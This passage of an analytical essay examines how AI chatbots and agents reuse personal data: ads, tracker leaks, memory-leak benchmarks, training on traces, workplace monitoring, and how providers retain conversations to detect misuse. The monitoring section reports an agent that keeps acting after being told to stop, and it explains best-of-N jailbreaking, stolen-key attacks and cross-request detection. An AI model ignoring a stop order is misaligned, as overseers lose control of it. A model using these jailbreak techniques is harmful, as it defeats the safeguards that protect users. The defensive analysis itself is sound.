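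The Cologne regional court ruled for the federation on 17 September 2026. According to Föhlisch, in *LG Köln*, it held that a chatbot operator needs explicit consent to process sensitive data, even if users volunteer the data. A company therefore cannot defend itself by saying it never asked about anyone's health. The court expects it to plan for users typing such things into an open text box.

The reasoning could cause trouble for generic ads too. A system has to recognise health conversations to keep ads out of them, which arguably means processing health data. One regional court's ruling doesn't bind the others, so OpenAI can still defend its reliance on legitimate interest.

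On 1 October, two weeks after the ruling, the data protection authority of the German state of Lower Saxony publicly warned of the privacy risks of personalised advertising in AI chatbots (LfD Niedersachsen, 2026). ChatGPT's ads had reached Europe in August. The warning carries no penalty, but it came within months of that launch, whereas the big American cases took years.

### The companies' case for personalisation

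Running ChatGPT is expensive and most people do not pay for it, so OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) defends advertising mainly as a way to keep the free and cheap plans fast and capable. It adds that people often use ChatGPT when comparing options, so a relevant ad can show them something they would otherwise have missed. In March the company reported no effect on its measures of consumer trust and said that users seldom dismissed the ads.

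The access argument is good, and the ad-free version of the Free plan makes the trade-off unusually clear, since users can see roughly what they get in return for seeing ads. The trust figures are weaker evidence, because people who don't know that an old conversation helped choose an ad have no reason to dismiss the ad or trust the service less.

The argument also supports ads in general better than it supports the use of memory. OpenAI gives the example of someone who is researching recipes and sees an ad for meal kits, which can be chosen from the current conversation alone. To justify using memory, the company would have to show how much more useful or profitable ads become when the system also draws on last year's conversations. It has published no such comparison.

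Conversation memory can help users. Someone with a chronic illness may be glad not to explain it every time, and an assistant that knows a user's budget gives better advice. But *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, from the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes the accumulated profile that makes this possible as a new input for advertising, model training and human review, and as something a court can demand.

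### What reaches outside trackers

Chat data can also reach third parties through the code that websites use to count visitors and measure ads. IMDEA Networks, a research institute in Madrid, examined nine services in 2026: ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Gemini, Microsoft Copilot, Mistral and Meta AI. KREMER LEGAL's *Wer liest bei KI-Chatbots mit?* (2026), a law firm's account of the study, reports that three of the nine websites passed automatically written chat summaries to third parties. Five gave third parties full access to conversations whose permalinks, the fixed web addresses of individual chats, were public. The recipients included Google, Meta and TikTok. Wannenmacher's *KI-Chatbots* (2026) describes Grok's risks as the most serious.

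Tracking code commonly reports the address and title of the page someone is viewing. On a chatbot's website, the title may be a summary such as "Cardiologist near the office", which the model wrote to help the user find the conversation again. California objected when Healthline shared article titles that suggested a diagnosis, and a chat title can be just as revealing. Sharing the address can be worse, because if it opens the conversation for anyone who has it, the tracker's owner can read the whole conversation.

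Nobody has shown that the trackers' owners use the leaked addresses to read conversations. The blogger ndurner makes this point in *LeakyLM* about an earlier IMDEA report on four services, which itself acknowledged having no such evidence. In that report, the leaked addresses could have exposed content only at Grok and in some configurations of Perplexity. ChatGPT and Claude sent out less, such as page titles, cookies and email addresses or coded versions of them. But IMDEA Networks' *Your conversations with AI may not be as private as you think* warns that trackers can link such data to a person's identity.

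*Tracking Conversations* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate team that tested a different set of services. The researchers typed a sensitive prompt into 20 chatbots and recorded the network traffic. Seventeen chatbots shared information with at least one third party, and three sent out readable text from both the prompt and the response.

### When the assistant reuses a memory itself

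An assistant can also reveal a stored fact to the wrong person by putting it in a message, with no advertiser or tracker involved. The logistics agent did this when it told the employee's manager about her heart while drafting a note about swapping shifts. The usual way to judge such cases is the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that information flows properly when it follows the norms of the setting. It can be proper to share a diagnosis with a cardiologist but not with a manager, so labeling the diagnosis "private" or "public" is not enough to judge the case.

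Mireshghallah and colleagues built a benchmark on this idea. They invented ten people and gave each about 147 facts covering areas such as finance, health, housing and relationships, many of them linked to a few life events, such as a divorce or a promotion. Each person also had about 46 tasks, each involving a recipient, such as negotiating a lease with a landlord. GPT-5 labelled every fact as necessary or inappropriate to share for every task, answering in turn as someone strict about privacy, someone pragmatic and someone unconcerned. The researchers scored only the facts that got the same label all three times. On average, a task had about seven facts to share and 84 to withhold.

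The model under test received all the person's memories and one task, and wrote the message five times. Another model checked which facts the messages stated in full. The violation score is the share of facts that the model revealed in at least one draft for a task where it should have withheld them. Completeness is the average share of necessary facts that a message included.

| Model | Violations | Completeness |
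|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.8% | 44.0% |
| GPT-5 | 25.1% | 56.6% |
| o3 | 38.5% | 55.0% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 44.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44.4% | 59.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.4% | 52.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 56.9% | 46.6% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 69.1% | 57.6% |

The violation column gives the share of a person's facts that leak in at least one of more than 200 drafts, not the share of messages that leak. Small risks add up over many messages, as they do over the years a record is kept. With one draft per task, GPT-5's score was 0.1% after one task and 9.6% after 40. For a person with 147 facts, 9.6% is about 14 facts leaked in 40 messages, or one for every three messages. The 25.1% figure counts five drafts of every message, but most people send only one, so 9.6% is closer to ordinary use.

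Some leaks were serious. In examples from GPT-5 and Qwen-3, a letter to a landlord mentioned a suspended nursing licence, a message to a personnel department gave a divorce case number, and a bank's loan officer learned how much weight the applicant had lost. The models were better at choosing the relevant area of a user's life than at choosing which facts within it to share. When GPT-5 wrote to a financial aid office, it shared 82% of the necessary financial facts but also 14% of the unnecessary ones.

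Telling the model to be careful helped only a little. Stricter instructions made GPT-5 leak less but also leave out more of what the recipient needed. Larger versions of Qwen-3 did better, but only up to a certain size. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced violations with almost no loss of completeness. The results suggest that the trade-off between privacy and usefulness, which Mireshghallah and colleagues stress, isn't fixed, since GPT-5 included nearly as many necessary facts as Qwen-3 32B with about a third of the violations.

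In another experiment, researchers held the facts needed for the tasks constant and gradually added inappropriate ones to memory, as happens when someone uses an assistant for years. GPT-5's violations rose steadily, but its completeness did not change.

The people in the test are synthetic, and a model produced the labels. *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory* (2026) reports that the published dataset lacks labels for a large part of its entries, which makes the results hard to reproduce. The judge counted only facts that a message stated in full, so it would have missed a broad hint. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and far stronger ones have appeared since. The percentages are therefore weak evidence of how often a current assistant leaks, though small risks add up in the same way for any model.

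The models also only wrote messages and could not send them. An employee can delete the sentence about her heart when she reviews a draft addressed to her manager, but she loses that check if an agent has permission to send the message itself. *CI-Work*, a newer benchmark, is closer to this situation because it simulates office work in which agents retrieve internal information and act on it. Frontier models broke the norms in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases, and the agents that completed more of the work often leaked more.

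Other 2026 tests cover narrower failures. *PersistBench* (2026) includes cases in which a memory from one area of a user's life surfaces in another. *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an assistant holds back a user's stored preferences when it writes to somebody else. A preference for jokes, for example, may not suit a letter to a court.

*Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (October 2026) covers privacy risks that arise across several sessions. Suppose the employee asks for a morning off one month, a desk nearer the lift the next, and later for help with a sick pay form. She has never mentioned an illness, but an agent that remembers all three requests could infer it and reveal it in a message to her manager.

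## How tool traces and usage data get new uses

An agent could infer that the logistics employee was ill from the three requests she typed herself. A tool trace also holds material that she never typed and may never have seen.

### What a trace adds to a chat log

A chat log of the cardiology booking would contain her request and the agent's confirmation. The tool trace also contains every message the mail search returned, a week of calendar entries and whatever the agent entered in the clinic's form. Programming agents collect far more. When a programmer types "fix the date bug", the agent may list folders, open dozens of files, run commands and read error messages. Any of this material can include a password, a customer's address or a colleague's comment about a difficult client.

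The trace also shows how someone works. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where programmers store and share code, says it may collect data from individual users of Copilot, its programming assistant, including file names, the structure of a project, how the user moves around it and which of Copilot's suggestions the user accepted or changed.

Other people appear in these records too. Suppose the mail search for "referral" returns ten messages from eight people, including the cardiologist's secretary and a colleague who wants to recommend a friend for a job. The eight may never have used the agent. They did not see its privacy notice, have no settings to change, and do not know that copies of their messages exist. A company that asks its user for permission to reuse the trace has asked only one of the nine people whose information it contains.

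The GDPR normally requires a controller that gets someone's personal data from another source to inform that person. It makes an exception where this would take disproportionate effort, and a company could plausibly invoke the exception for every sender in a mailbox. Anthropic has a Non-User Privacy Policy for such people, according to its *Updates to our Privacy Policy*. In July 2026 it also added details to its main policy about the data it receives when Claude carries out multi-step tasks in connected apps, but the colleague with the job-hunting friend has no reason to look for either document.

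### Chats and coding sessions as training data

On 28 August 2025, Anthropic announced that it would train models on chats and coding sessions from its personal plans if users allowed it. Existing users had to choose by 8 October to continue using Claude, according to Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025). But training was the default, as the law firm Goldfarb's *Updates to Anthropic's Claude AI Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) noted, so anyone who clicked through the pop-up without reading it agreed to training.

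On 25 March 2026, GitHub announced that from 24 April it would train on data from individual Copilot users unless they opted out. It had previously said that it did not train on data from any plan, according to *I checked the settings* (2026), a post by the Japanese IT company Classmethod. Users who had already opted out of letting GitHub use their data for product improvement did not have to opt out again.

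| | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 August 2025 | 25 March 2026 |
| Took effect | On acceptance, by 8 October 2025 | 24 April 2026 |
| Default | Training on | Training on |
| If the user refuses | No training on new sessions; 30-day retention | GitHub stops collecting from that point |
| Retention if the user allows training | Five years | Not stated in the notices |
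| Customers left out | Business, government, education, API | Copilot Business and Enterprise |

Claude's new retention period is about 60 times as long as the old one, which leaves far more time for a session to be put to another use. Even when users refuse to let their chats be used for training, Anthropic may still improve its safeguards by training on chats that its safety systems flag.

Both companies exempt business customers, probably because a large customer can negotiate a contract or leave. The sensitivity of the data doesn't fully explain the exemption, since a referral letter reveals just as much in a personal account as in a work one.

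The two changes are hard to call function creep for users, because both companies announced them weeks before they took full effect. Anthropic also applied its change only to new or resumed sessions, although resuming an old conversation could bring it under the new terms. The change fits Koops's definition much better for other people whose messages and code appear in the sessions, since they could not have noticed it.

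### Private code "at rest"

GitHub promises not to train on the contents of private repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. When a user works on that code with Copilot, the parts that Copilot processes become interaction data, which GitHub may use for training. This distinction protected most of a project when an assistant processed only the lines around the cursor, but it protects less when an agent opens fifty files to find one fault, because the code the agent reads becomes interaction data.

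The person using Copilot controls the opt-out, but may not have written the code. GitHub excludes repositories that belong to enterprise customers, even if the user has a personal plan. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* is stricter and bars staff from using personal plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval.

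GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) also widened the stated purposes for using personal data. GitHub may now use it to develop and train its "products, services, and technologies", and may share it with Microsoft for developing AI. A user's opt-out also applies to Microsoft, and GitHub does not give the data to outside model providers. In the EU and the UK, GitHub's legal ground is legitimate interest. The Article 29 Working Party considered purposes this broad too vague, and *Digi*, which concerned tests and corrections in a customer database, does not obviously cover them.

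### Why companies want real traces

A trace records which file the programmer opened first, which suggestion she rejected and which command failed. Public code shows only the finished program, so traces let a model learn from attempts as well as results. GitHub trained its early models on public code and hand-crafted samples. When it added interaction data from Microsoft employees, users accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several programming languages.

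Anthropic also argues that real conversations help it build systems that detect harmful content more accurately and flag fewer harmless chats. This is plausible, since invented examples of misuse probably differ from what people actually type.

But the evidence in these announcements is thin. GitHub gave no figures, and a programmer can accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw. The Microsoft result is also an argument against using customers' data unless they opt out. GitHub improved its models with data from its parent company's staff and planned to add its own employees' data. It has not shown how much more it gains from users who never opened the settings page. Paid volunteers could supply at least some of the same data, and a company could ask them to work on projects that contain nobody else's messages.

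### Meta records its own staff

In April 2026, Meta told its American staff that software on their work computers would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots, as Roytburg (2026) reported. Meta wanted to use the data to teach agents ordinary tasks, such as choosing from a drop-down menu. Its chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, expected agents eventually to do most tasks, with staff giving instructions and checking the results, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*.

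A Meta spokesperson said the programme was solely for AI training and had nothing to do with surveillance or performance reviews, according to heise online's *Meta records employee mouse movements and keystrokes for AI training*. Staff could not opt out at first. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) reported that, after protests, Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time or ask for an exemption. The pauses were partly meant to let people schedule personal appointments, but employees had to remember to start them.

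In June, Meta found that anyone in the company could open the collected data. According to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*, an internal notice said that 45,000 database tables held employee data, including full prompts, private conversations and "people and performance data". Bosworth admitted that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review. Meta said it had no indication that anyone had accessed the data improperly. TechRadar's *Meta investigates security concerns of internal mouse-tracking tech* also reports an allegation that the system stored tax and medical information unencrypted.

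Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that Meta suspended the programme and had not resumed it by September, by which time more than 1,800 employees had signed a petition against it. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the recordings.

Meta collected the data for training from the start, so the programme itself was not function creep. The exposure was a security failure, and there is no evidence that a manager used the recordings to judge anyone. The case matters because little enforced the promise to use the data for a single purpose. While the tables were open, no technical control stopped a manager from looking up a member of staff. The recordings also included people who had not been told about them, since a screenshot of a chat window shows what everyone in the chat has written.

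### From usage counts to appraisals

Some employers already consider AI use when they assess staff. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, chief executive of the online-shopping company Shopify, told employees that the company would add questions about AI use to its performance reviews, which involves no logs. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that the consulting firm Accenture had gone further. It had begun collecting data on some senior employees' weekly log-ins to its AI tools, and had told them that use of the tools would count in promotion decisions.

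Accenture's log-in data is the same sort of telemetry as the table that the logistics firm's manager took to an appraisal. The main difference is that Accenture told the employees concerned, so they could object or log in more often. Log-ins are a poor measure because anyone who wants a promotion can log in every week without using the tool for anything useful.

Older monitoring data has been reused in similar ways. The pharmacist Lannie Duong told the Associated Press that her employer tracked the length of her calls and appointments, then asked in performance evaluations why she took so long with each patient, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know* (2026). The times did not show that many of her patients had chronic conditions and some needed interpreters. This may be function creep, since a clinic needs appointment times to run its schedule,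 but Duong's employer may also have meant to use them in appraisals from the beginning. In the same article, a writing teacher discovered that an administrator was reading her students' papers, which, like the messages in the employee's mailbox, were written for someone else.

These cases involve questionnaires, log-ins, appointment times and essays, and none involves a manager judging an employee by an agent's tool traces. That use is easy to imagine, because companies can already export the traces. It would also create a new kind of error, because the agent often acts under the employee's account. The log may show her opening a calendar entry marked "HR, confidential" when she only asked the agent to find a free morning. A manager who treats the log as a record of her own actions would blame her for opening the entry and credit her with tasks the agent completed.

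### Where monitoring software sends its data

Employers often buy monitoring tools from outside vendors, and those vendors have their own suppliers. Kaplan, Nguyen and colleagues tested nine such platforms, including Hubstaff, Deputy and Time Doctor 2, in *Workplace Monitoring Platforms Are Sharing Your Data* (2026). They registered as an employer, set up the software, then logged in as a worker. They used the program HTTP Toolkit to intercept what each platform sent out, according to Northeastern Global News' *Companies share workers' information with third-party firms like Google and Facebook* (2026).

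All nine platforms sent identifying details, such as names, email addresses and employers, to outside companies within a single session. The researchers counted 121 instances, and the recipients included Google, Microsoft, Facebook and the advertising company AppLovin. The platforms also sent data about online activity, such as IP addresses and pages visited, to 145 outside domains, with each platform sending data to between 14 and 54 of them. Three of the nine could track a worker's exact location at any time.

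Only two of the nine vendors named their recipients publicly, and Kaplan and colleagues found both lists incomplete. An employer who read the privacy policies before buying would therefore not have learned everywhere the data went.

The study is good evidence of what data left the software. Most of it was contact details and web-tracking data, not keystrokes or screenshots. Only 45 of the 121 instances involved ordinary workers' accounts, and the rest involved managers'. Some recipients, such as the payment company Stripe, are ordinary suppliers. Recipients may have reused the data, but the researchers did not observe what they did with it. Northeastern University announced that the platforms shared data with "hundreds" of data brokers and technology companies, but a count of 145 domains does not support that. Deputy replied that it shares only the minimum necessary with trusted vendors,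 and that most of that data is non-identifiable.

None of the nine is a service for inspecting agents. But a deployer may send agent traces to an outside analytics company, and a trace contains much more than a name and an email address. Researchers could test agent-inspection services the same way, by running an agent on invented data and watching where the data goes.

### California's new rules

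Since 1 January 2026, mid-size and larger businesses in California have had to carry out a privacy risk assessment before many uses of staff data, according to the employment law firm Littler. These uses include automated tools that infer staff performance or reliability from systematic observation, according to another firm, Fisher Phillips. Software that rated staff from their agent logs would probably be covered. However, the company writes the assessment itself, and GM's policy also called for risk assessments.

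On 30 September 2026 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed four laws on AI and surveillance at work, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The most relevant is SB 947, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) describes how it works:

- An employer may not discipline or dismiss someone solely on the output of an automated system.
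- If the employer relies mainly on such a system, a person must check the result against the underlying data or other evidence, and drop it if it does not hold up.
- The employer must notify the worker, who can then obtain a description of the personal data that the system used.

The last rule could expose reuse inside a company, which regulators rarely discover. Like the driver who obtained his file from LexisNexis, a dismissed employee could learn that the system had used her agent's traces, but only after losing her job. SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, so it would not apply to a poor appraisal or a missed promotion. It also may not cover a manager who only reads a table of usage figures, because its rules apply only when an automated system helps make the decision. The civil penalty is $500, although the state's Labor Commissioner can also order an employer to reinstate the worker.

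From January 2027, AB 1883 bans AI tools that infer employees' emotions or collect data from their nervous systems, but employers can still use other surveillance tools, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg (2026). AB 1331 originally limited surveillance in staff-only areas and off-duty hours, but legislators narrowed it to bathrooms, according to the bill text published by CalMatters. The fourth law, SB 951, concerns layoffs caused by AI. In *Are You Sure You're Not Being Surveilled At Work?*, Lansing (2026) reports that a coalition of research and labour groups, which collected accounts from 25 Californian workers, considers the four laws a useful baseline but not comprehensive enough.

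None of the four restricts who may receive workers' data. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, a 2025 bill would have barred employers from selling, licensing or transferring that data to anyone except a vendor contracted to analyse it.

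## Whether safety monitoring requires the provider to keep conversations

A provider could stop training on agents' records, and an employer could stop using them to rate staff, without making the agents less safe. Monitoring for misuse is harder to give up, because a provider that never looks at what its agents do cannot tell whether somebody is using one to break into a hospital's network. People therefore object least to the monitoring log, although it can hold the same referral letters and mailbox searches as any other record. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI publicly disagreed about how much of this log a provider has to keep.

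### The argument for retention

The case for keeping conversations has three premises:

1. Some serious misuse shows only when someone looks at many requests together.
2. Finding that misuse requires storing the content of the requests for a while.
3. The provider must hold that content and be able to read it.

If all three are true, a provider has to keep its customers' conversations, even those of customers who want zero data retention. But a customer can agree that attacks are spread over many requests and still doubt that the provider has to be the one to store those requests.

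### Misuse spread over many requests

A common example is best-of-N jailbreaking, which Anthropic describes on its retention page. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its makers trained it to refuse. In a best-of-N attack, the attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of one prompt in the hope that one will work, and each failure looks like an ordinary refused request. If, for illustration, each variation had a 1% chance of working, 300 of them would give a 95% chance of at least one success.

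Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports a less obvious example from Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy. Somebody asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. A consultant testing a client's network might ask the same questions, so the combination justifies a closer look but does not prove an attack.

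The most concrete evidence concerns stolen accounts. In its August risk report, Anthropic described attackers who used a customer's stolen account or API key against that customer's own systems and staff. It had caught several of these attacks only by looking across requests, according to the security blog rud.is (2026). *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes another operation from Anthropic's reports, which targeted roughly 50 organisations. An AI agent delegated attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives an example that involves no attacker, in which an agent continues to act after being told to stop.

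These cases show that some misuse cannot be detected from a single request, but not how common such misuse is. "Several" could be a large or a tiny share of the attacks Anthropic found, and nobody knows how many it missed.

### What a detector has to remember

Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system cannot detect behaviour over time unless it retains something over time. But what it retains can be much less than a conversation.

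To catch best-of-N jailbreaking, a provider could count refused requests per account. It could also store a fingerprint of each prompt, a short code that can be used to spot near-duplicates without revealing the text. Telemetry might be enough to catch a stolen key, much as a bank notices a stolen card from where and when someone uses it.

Houze's example is harder. Software could label each conversation by topic and store only the labels, such as "software weakness" and "avoiding detection", but someone has to think of the labels beforehand. If investigators learn of a new kind of attack in July, they can search June's text for it, but June's labels won't include it. The text also helps them tell the consultant from the burglar. These are the best reasons for storing content, and they apply more to new and ambiguous attacks than to jailbreaks or stolen keys.

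Anthropic already kept its classifiers' results for customers with zero data retention, so it had some memory across requests before it began requiring more retention. In its announcements, it does not compare what it can detect from those results with what it can detect from the full text. That comparison would help most in deciding whether keeping the text is necessary.

### Anthropic's 30-day rule

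On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable is on general sale and has extra safeguards, particularly against cyberattacks and biological weapons. Only approved partners can use Mythos. Anthropic announced that it would keep all prompts to these models and their outputs for 30 days, on every platform that offers them.

Nothing changed for personal accounts, since Anthropic already stored their chats. The rule affected businesses with zero data retention, which had to turn on retention in any workspace where they wanted to use the new models but could keep zero retention in the others.

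Anthropic promised not to use the data to train new Claude models or for "any non-safety-related purpose", according to a launch announcement quoted on the forum Hacker News. It said it would delete the data after 30 days in "almost all cases". One commenter objected to the word "almost" and said that for a programming agent, "all traffic" means the whole codebase.

Many businesses declined to use Fable 5, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an analysis published by the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on puzzles it keeps private, did not run its verified tests on Fable 5 because doing so would have exposed the questions. In the August risk report, Anthropic called the retention rule essential and predicted that it would be unpopular and could hurt the business, especially if competitors did not follow. A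 company seldom gives up sales for a safeguard it doesn't believe in, so this is good evidence that Anthropic was sincere, though whether it was right depends on the alternatives.

The rule weakens the claim that the provider must hold the data, because from the start it allowed a company other than the model's maker to store conversations. According to Anthropic, when a customer uses Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud, the retained conversations stay with Amazon or Google.

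### OpenAI's alternative

On 19 August OpenAI previewed a system called Private Safety Processing, which is meant to find patterns across requests while leaving zero data retention in place. According to OpenAI, it works in five steps:

1. A customer's software sends a request, and the model answers it.
2. The content goes into storage that the customer controls. OpenAI is also developing an option to store it on its own servers, encrypted with keys that the customer controls and that OpenAI's staff do not have.
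3. Automated software examines related requests together.
4. If it finds a risk, the customer gets the full alert. OpenAI gets only the category and severity.
5. OpenAI uses that signal to decide whether to act against the account. The customer can investigate in its own records, and may share content with OpenAI to appeal or to help an investigation.

The exception for possible child sexual abuse images remains, because American law requires OpenAI to report them. The system covers eligible business and API customers, but not people with personal ChatGPT accounts.

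OpenAI was testing Private Safety Processing with early customers in August. It planned to start the rollout and publish a white paper in September. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the technical details were not public at the time of the preview.

### Anthropic's second design

On 1 September, less than two weeks after OpenAI's preview, Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it had designed with more than 100 customers, including large American banks. According to Anthropic, many of them accepted the security argument for retention but could not let Anthropic hold the data. Adding a company that stores their data would have required them to notify their own customers and rewrite contracts. Some also work under rules that limit who may see legal advice or drug-safety reports, and Anthropic's reviewers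 were not allowed to see them.

EFS lets customers store the conversations in their own cloud accounts, under their own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of these conversations for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials. When it finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a "Safety Case", which the customer's security team collects and investigates. According to Pogorelec, a Safety Case contains no prompts or responses, and staff at Anthropic and the cloud company cannot review the conversations. Customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service get the same checks from Amazon or Google, and the data stays within that company's systems.

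Customer storage, customer keys and fully automated review are separate options, and a customer has to switch on each one. A firm that enabled only storage could therefore have EFS and still permit human review by Anthropic.

Anthropic had started using EFS with its first customers by late November, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic despliega Enterprise Frontier Safeguards para que las empresas guarden sus datos* (2026). Pogorelec describes it as a public beta. The version for Microsoft's cloud had not yet been released. The 30-day rule remains the default for everyone else. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six models subject to the rule, three Fable and three Mythos, with the latest two added on 9 November.

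| | 30-day rule | Private Safety Processing | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who stores the conversations | Anthropic, or the cloud company that sells the model | Customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | Customer, in its own cloud account |
| Who holds the keys | Anthropic, unless an eligible customer supplies its own | Customer | Customer, if it chooses to |
| What the software reports | Content flagged for Anthropic's reviewers | Full alert to the customer, category and severity to OpenAI | Safety Case without prompts or responses, to the customer |
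| Who investigates | A few approved Anthropic reviewers | Customer | Customer |
| Last announced stage | In force since 9 June | Tests in August, rollout planned for September | Public beta in late November |

### Does the provider have to hold the content?

Both newer designs allow for misuse that is spread over many requests, and both still rely on stored content. Neither requires the provider to hold that content in a form its staff can read. The two companies with the most experience of the problem built these systems, so if the systems work, staff-readable storage appears unnecessary for monitoring business customers.

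It is too early to tell whether they do. None of the announcements gives a detection rate or a false-alarm rate, and neither company had published an independent audit at the time of the September announcement, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*. Gogia remarked that an architecture like OpenAI's is feasible and that the hard part is verifying it.

From 1 September, Anthropic also offered eligible customers zero data retention on its Fable models until EFS was ready, which is difficult to square with calling retention essential. The offer covers customers' own internal applications, and Anthropic can withdraw it if it sees misuse. Anthropic kept its real-time classifiers running. If the offer is defensible because it was a small risk, taken for a few months with vetted customers, then the need for stored conversations depends on who the customer is.

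Neither newer design clearly solves the problem of a customer who is also the attacker. A bank whose API key is stolen should get the alert, but if the customer itself is planning the attack, the alert warns the attacker, and the evidence lies in an account the attacker controls. OpenAI's design handles this better than Anthropic's description of EFS, since OpenAI receives the category and severity and can close the account. A provider can also reduce the problem by offering these arrangements only to organisations it has checked. The argument for provider-held logs is still fairly strong for an anonymous customer who has just signed up with a credit card.

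Attackers can also spread their work over several unconnected companies' accounts. If each company keeps its own conversations, the provider has to compare alerts instead, and it might not be able to tell from a category and a severity that two alerts belong to the same attack.

Even if a provider's staff cannot read a customer's conversations, its software may still do so. The DeepLearning.AI analysis points out that the software has to decrypt and read conversations to scan them, wherever they are. Customer-held keys make this access visible. When Anthropic uses a customer's key under the service it offers for some stored data, each operation appears in the customer's own cloud audit log. The customer can see when the software opened the data, but still has to trust the provider about what the software looked for.

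### How far "safety" stretches

Moving the logs out of the provider's hands matters because the purpose attached to them is broad. "Safety" covers even more than "IT-security purposes", a phrase that the Article 29 Working Party already found too vague. Suppose the logistics employee's booking ran on Fable 5 under the 30-day rule. A provider could describe each of these uses of her trace as safety work:

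- software scans it for signs that somebody has stolen her login;
- a reviewer opens it because the names of heart drugs triggered a false alarm;
- engineers add it to the training data for the classifier, so that the false alarm does not happen again;
- engineers train the next model on it, so that the model handles medical requests more carefully;
- researchers study it with thousands of others to learn how agents make mistakes.

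Each use resembles the one before, as with the telemetry table that was first used for billing and eventually for an appraisal. She would probably expect the scan and could understand the review, but the research project has little to do with catching criminals.

Anthropic's launch promise excluded training new Claude models but listed reducing false positives among the purposes. Engineers commonly do this by training a classifier on examples it got wrong. A classifier that returns only a score is much less likely than a chatbot to repeat her letter to a stranger, but a copy of the letter in a training set can still outlast the 30 days.

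EFS has a tighter limit. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not use the information to train models or classifiers. A company can therefore state a safety purpose precisely enough for outsiders to tell what it excludes.

### Training on flagged chats

This limit does not protect personal accounts. Anthropic may use their flagged chats to train its safeguards even if the user has opted out of training. Most flagged chats may be harmless, so the rule may not mainly affect wrongdoers.

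Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 is misuse, and that a classifier catches 90% of the misuse and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless conversations. These figures are invented, but a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would be very good. Among ten million conversations, the classifier would flag 900 of the 1,000 cases of misuse and about 10,000 of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations. Roughly 92% of the flagged conversations would be harmless.

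Among innocent users, classifiers trained to spot attacks and poisons are most likely to flag security engineers, nurses, chemistry students and novelists. Anthropic can keep their flagged chats for two years and train on them.

The argument for overriding a user's refusal to have their chats used to train the safety classifier is that people who misuse a model would all refuse if they could. This justifies using chats confirmed as misuse. The argument is weaker for false alarms, which help teach the classifier what to ignore, because the users flagged by mistake did nothing to lose the right to refuse. A provider could ask these users for permission once a reviewer has cleared them, but asking would reveal that somebody had read the chat.

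### One retention page, three versions

Anthropic's page on the 30-day rule changed between June and October. A copy from launch day, titled *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, differs in several places from the July and October versions.

| | June | July | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "trust and safety purposes" | "to support our safety work" | As in July |
| When staff may read a conversation | Software flagged it for "potential serious harm", or the customer asked in writing | Through a controlled path, "for example" after a flag for "potential harm" | As in July |
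| Reviewers' tools | Prevent export, copying and downloading | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Record of each access | Tamper-proof log | Tamper-proof log | Tamper-proof log |
| What Anthropic keeps beyond 30 days | Data in a safety investigation, or that the law requires it to keep | Data its software has flagged, or that the law requires it to keep | As in July |
| White paper on threats and privacy controls | Referred to | Referred to | Not referred to |

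Technology companies call the department that enforces their rules against users "trust and safety", but "safety work" at an AI company can include research on the models. In June staff could read a conversation on only two grounds, but since July the words "for example" have left room for others. The change to the deletion rule may matter most, because somebody presumably has to open a safety investigation, while software can flag thousands of conversations a day.

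The new wording does not prove that Anthropic changed its practice. Its reviewers may have worked the same way all year, with the same restricted tools, and the July text may just describe their work more accurately. Part of the July text is arguably firmer than the June version, since it starts from the rule that no staff can read retained conversations by default. The changes also have not all gone in the same direction. As of November, Anthropic's *Covered Models* page again limits the exception to data subject to a safety investigation or a legal duty. But the page gives 30 days as a minimum, so customers know when deletion may begin but not when it must happen.

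The changes still matter for function creep because a regulator or customer can hold a company to its written purpose. A customer who had not saved the June page could not easily have noticed the difference.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

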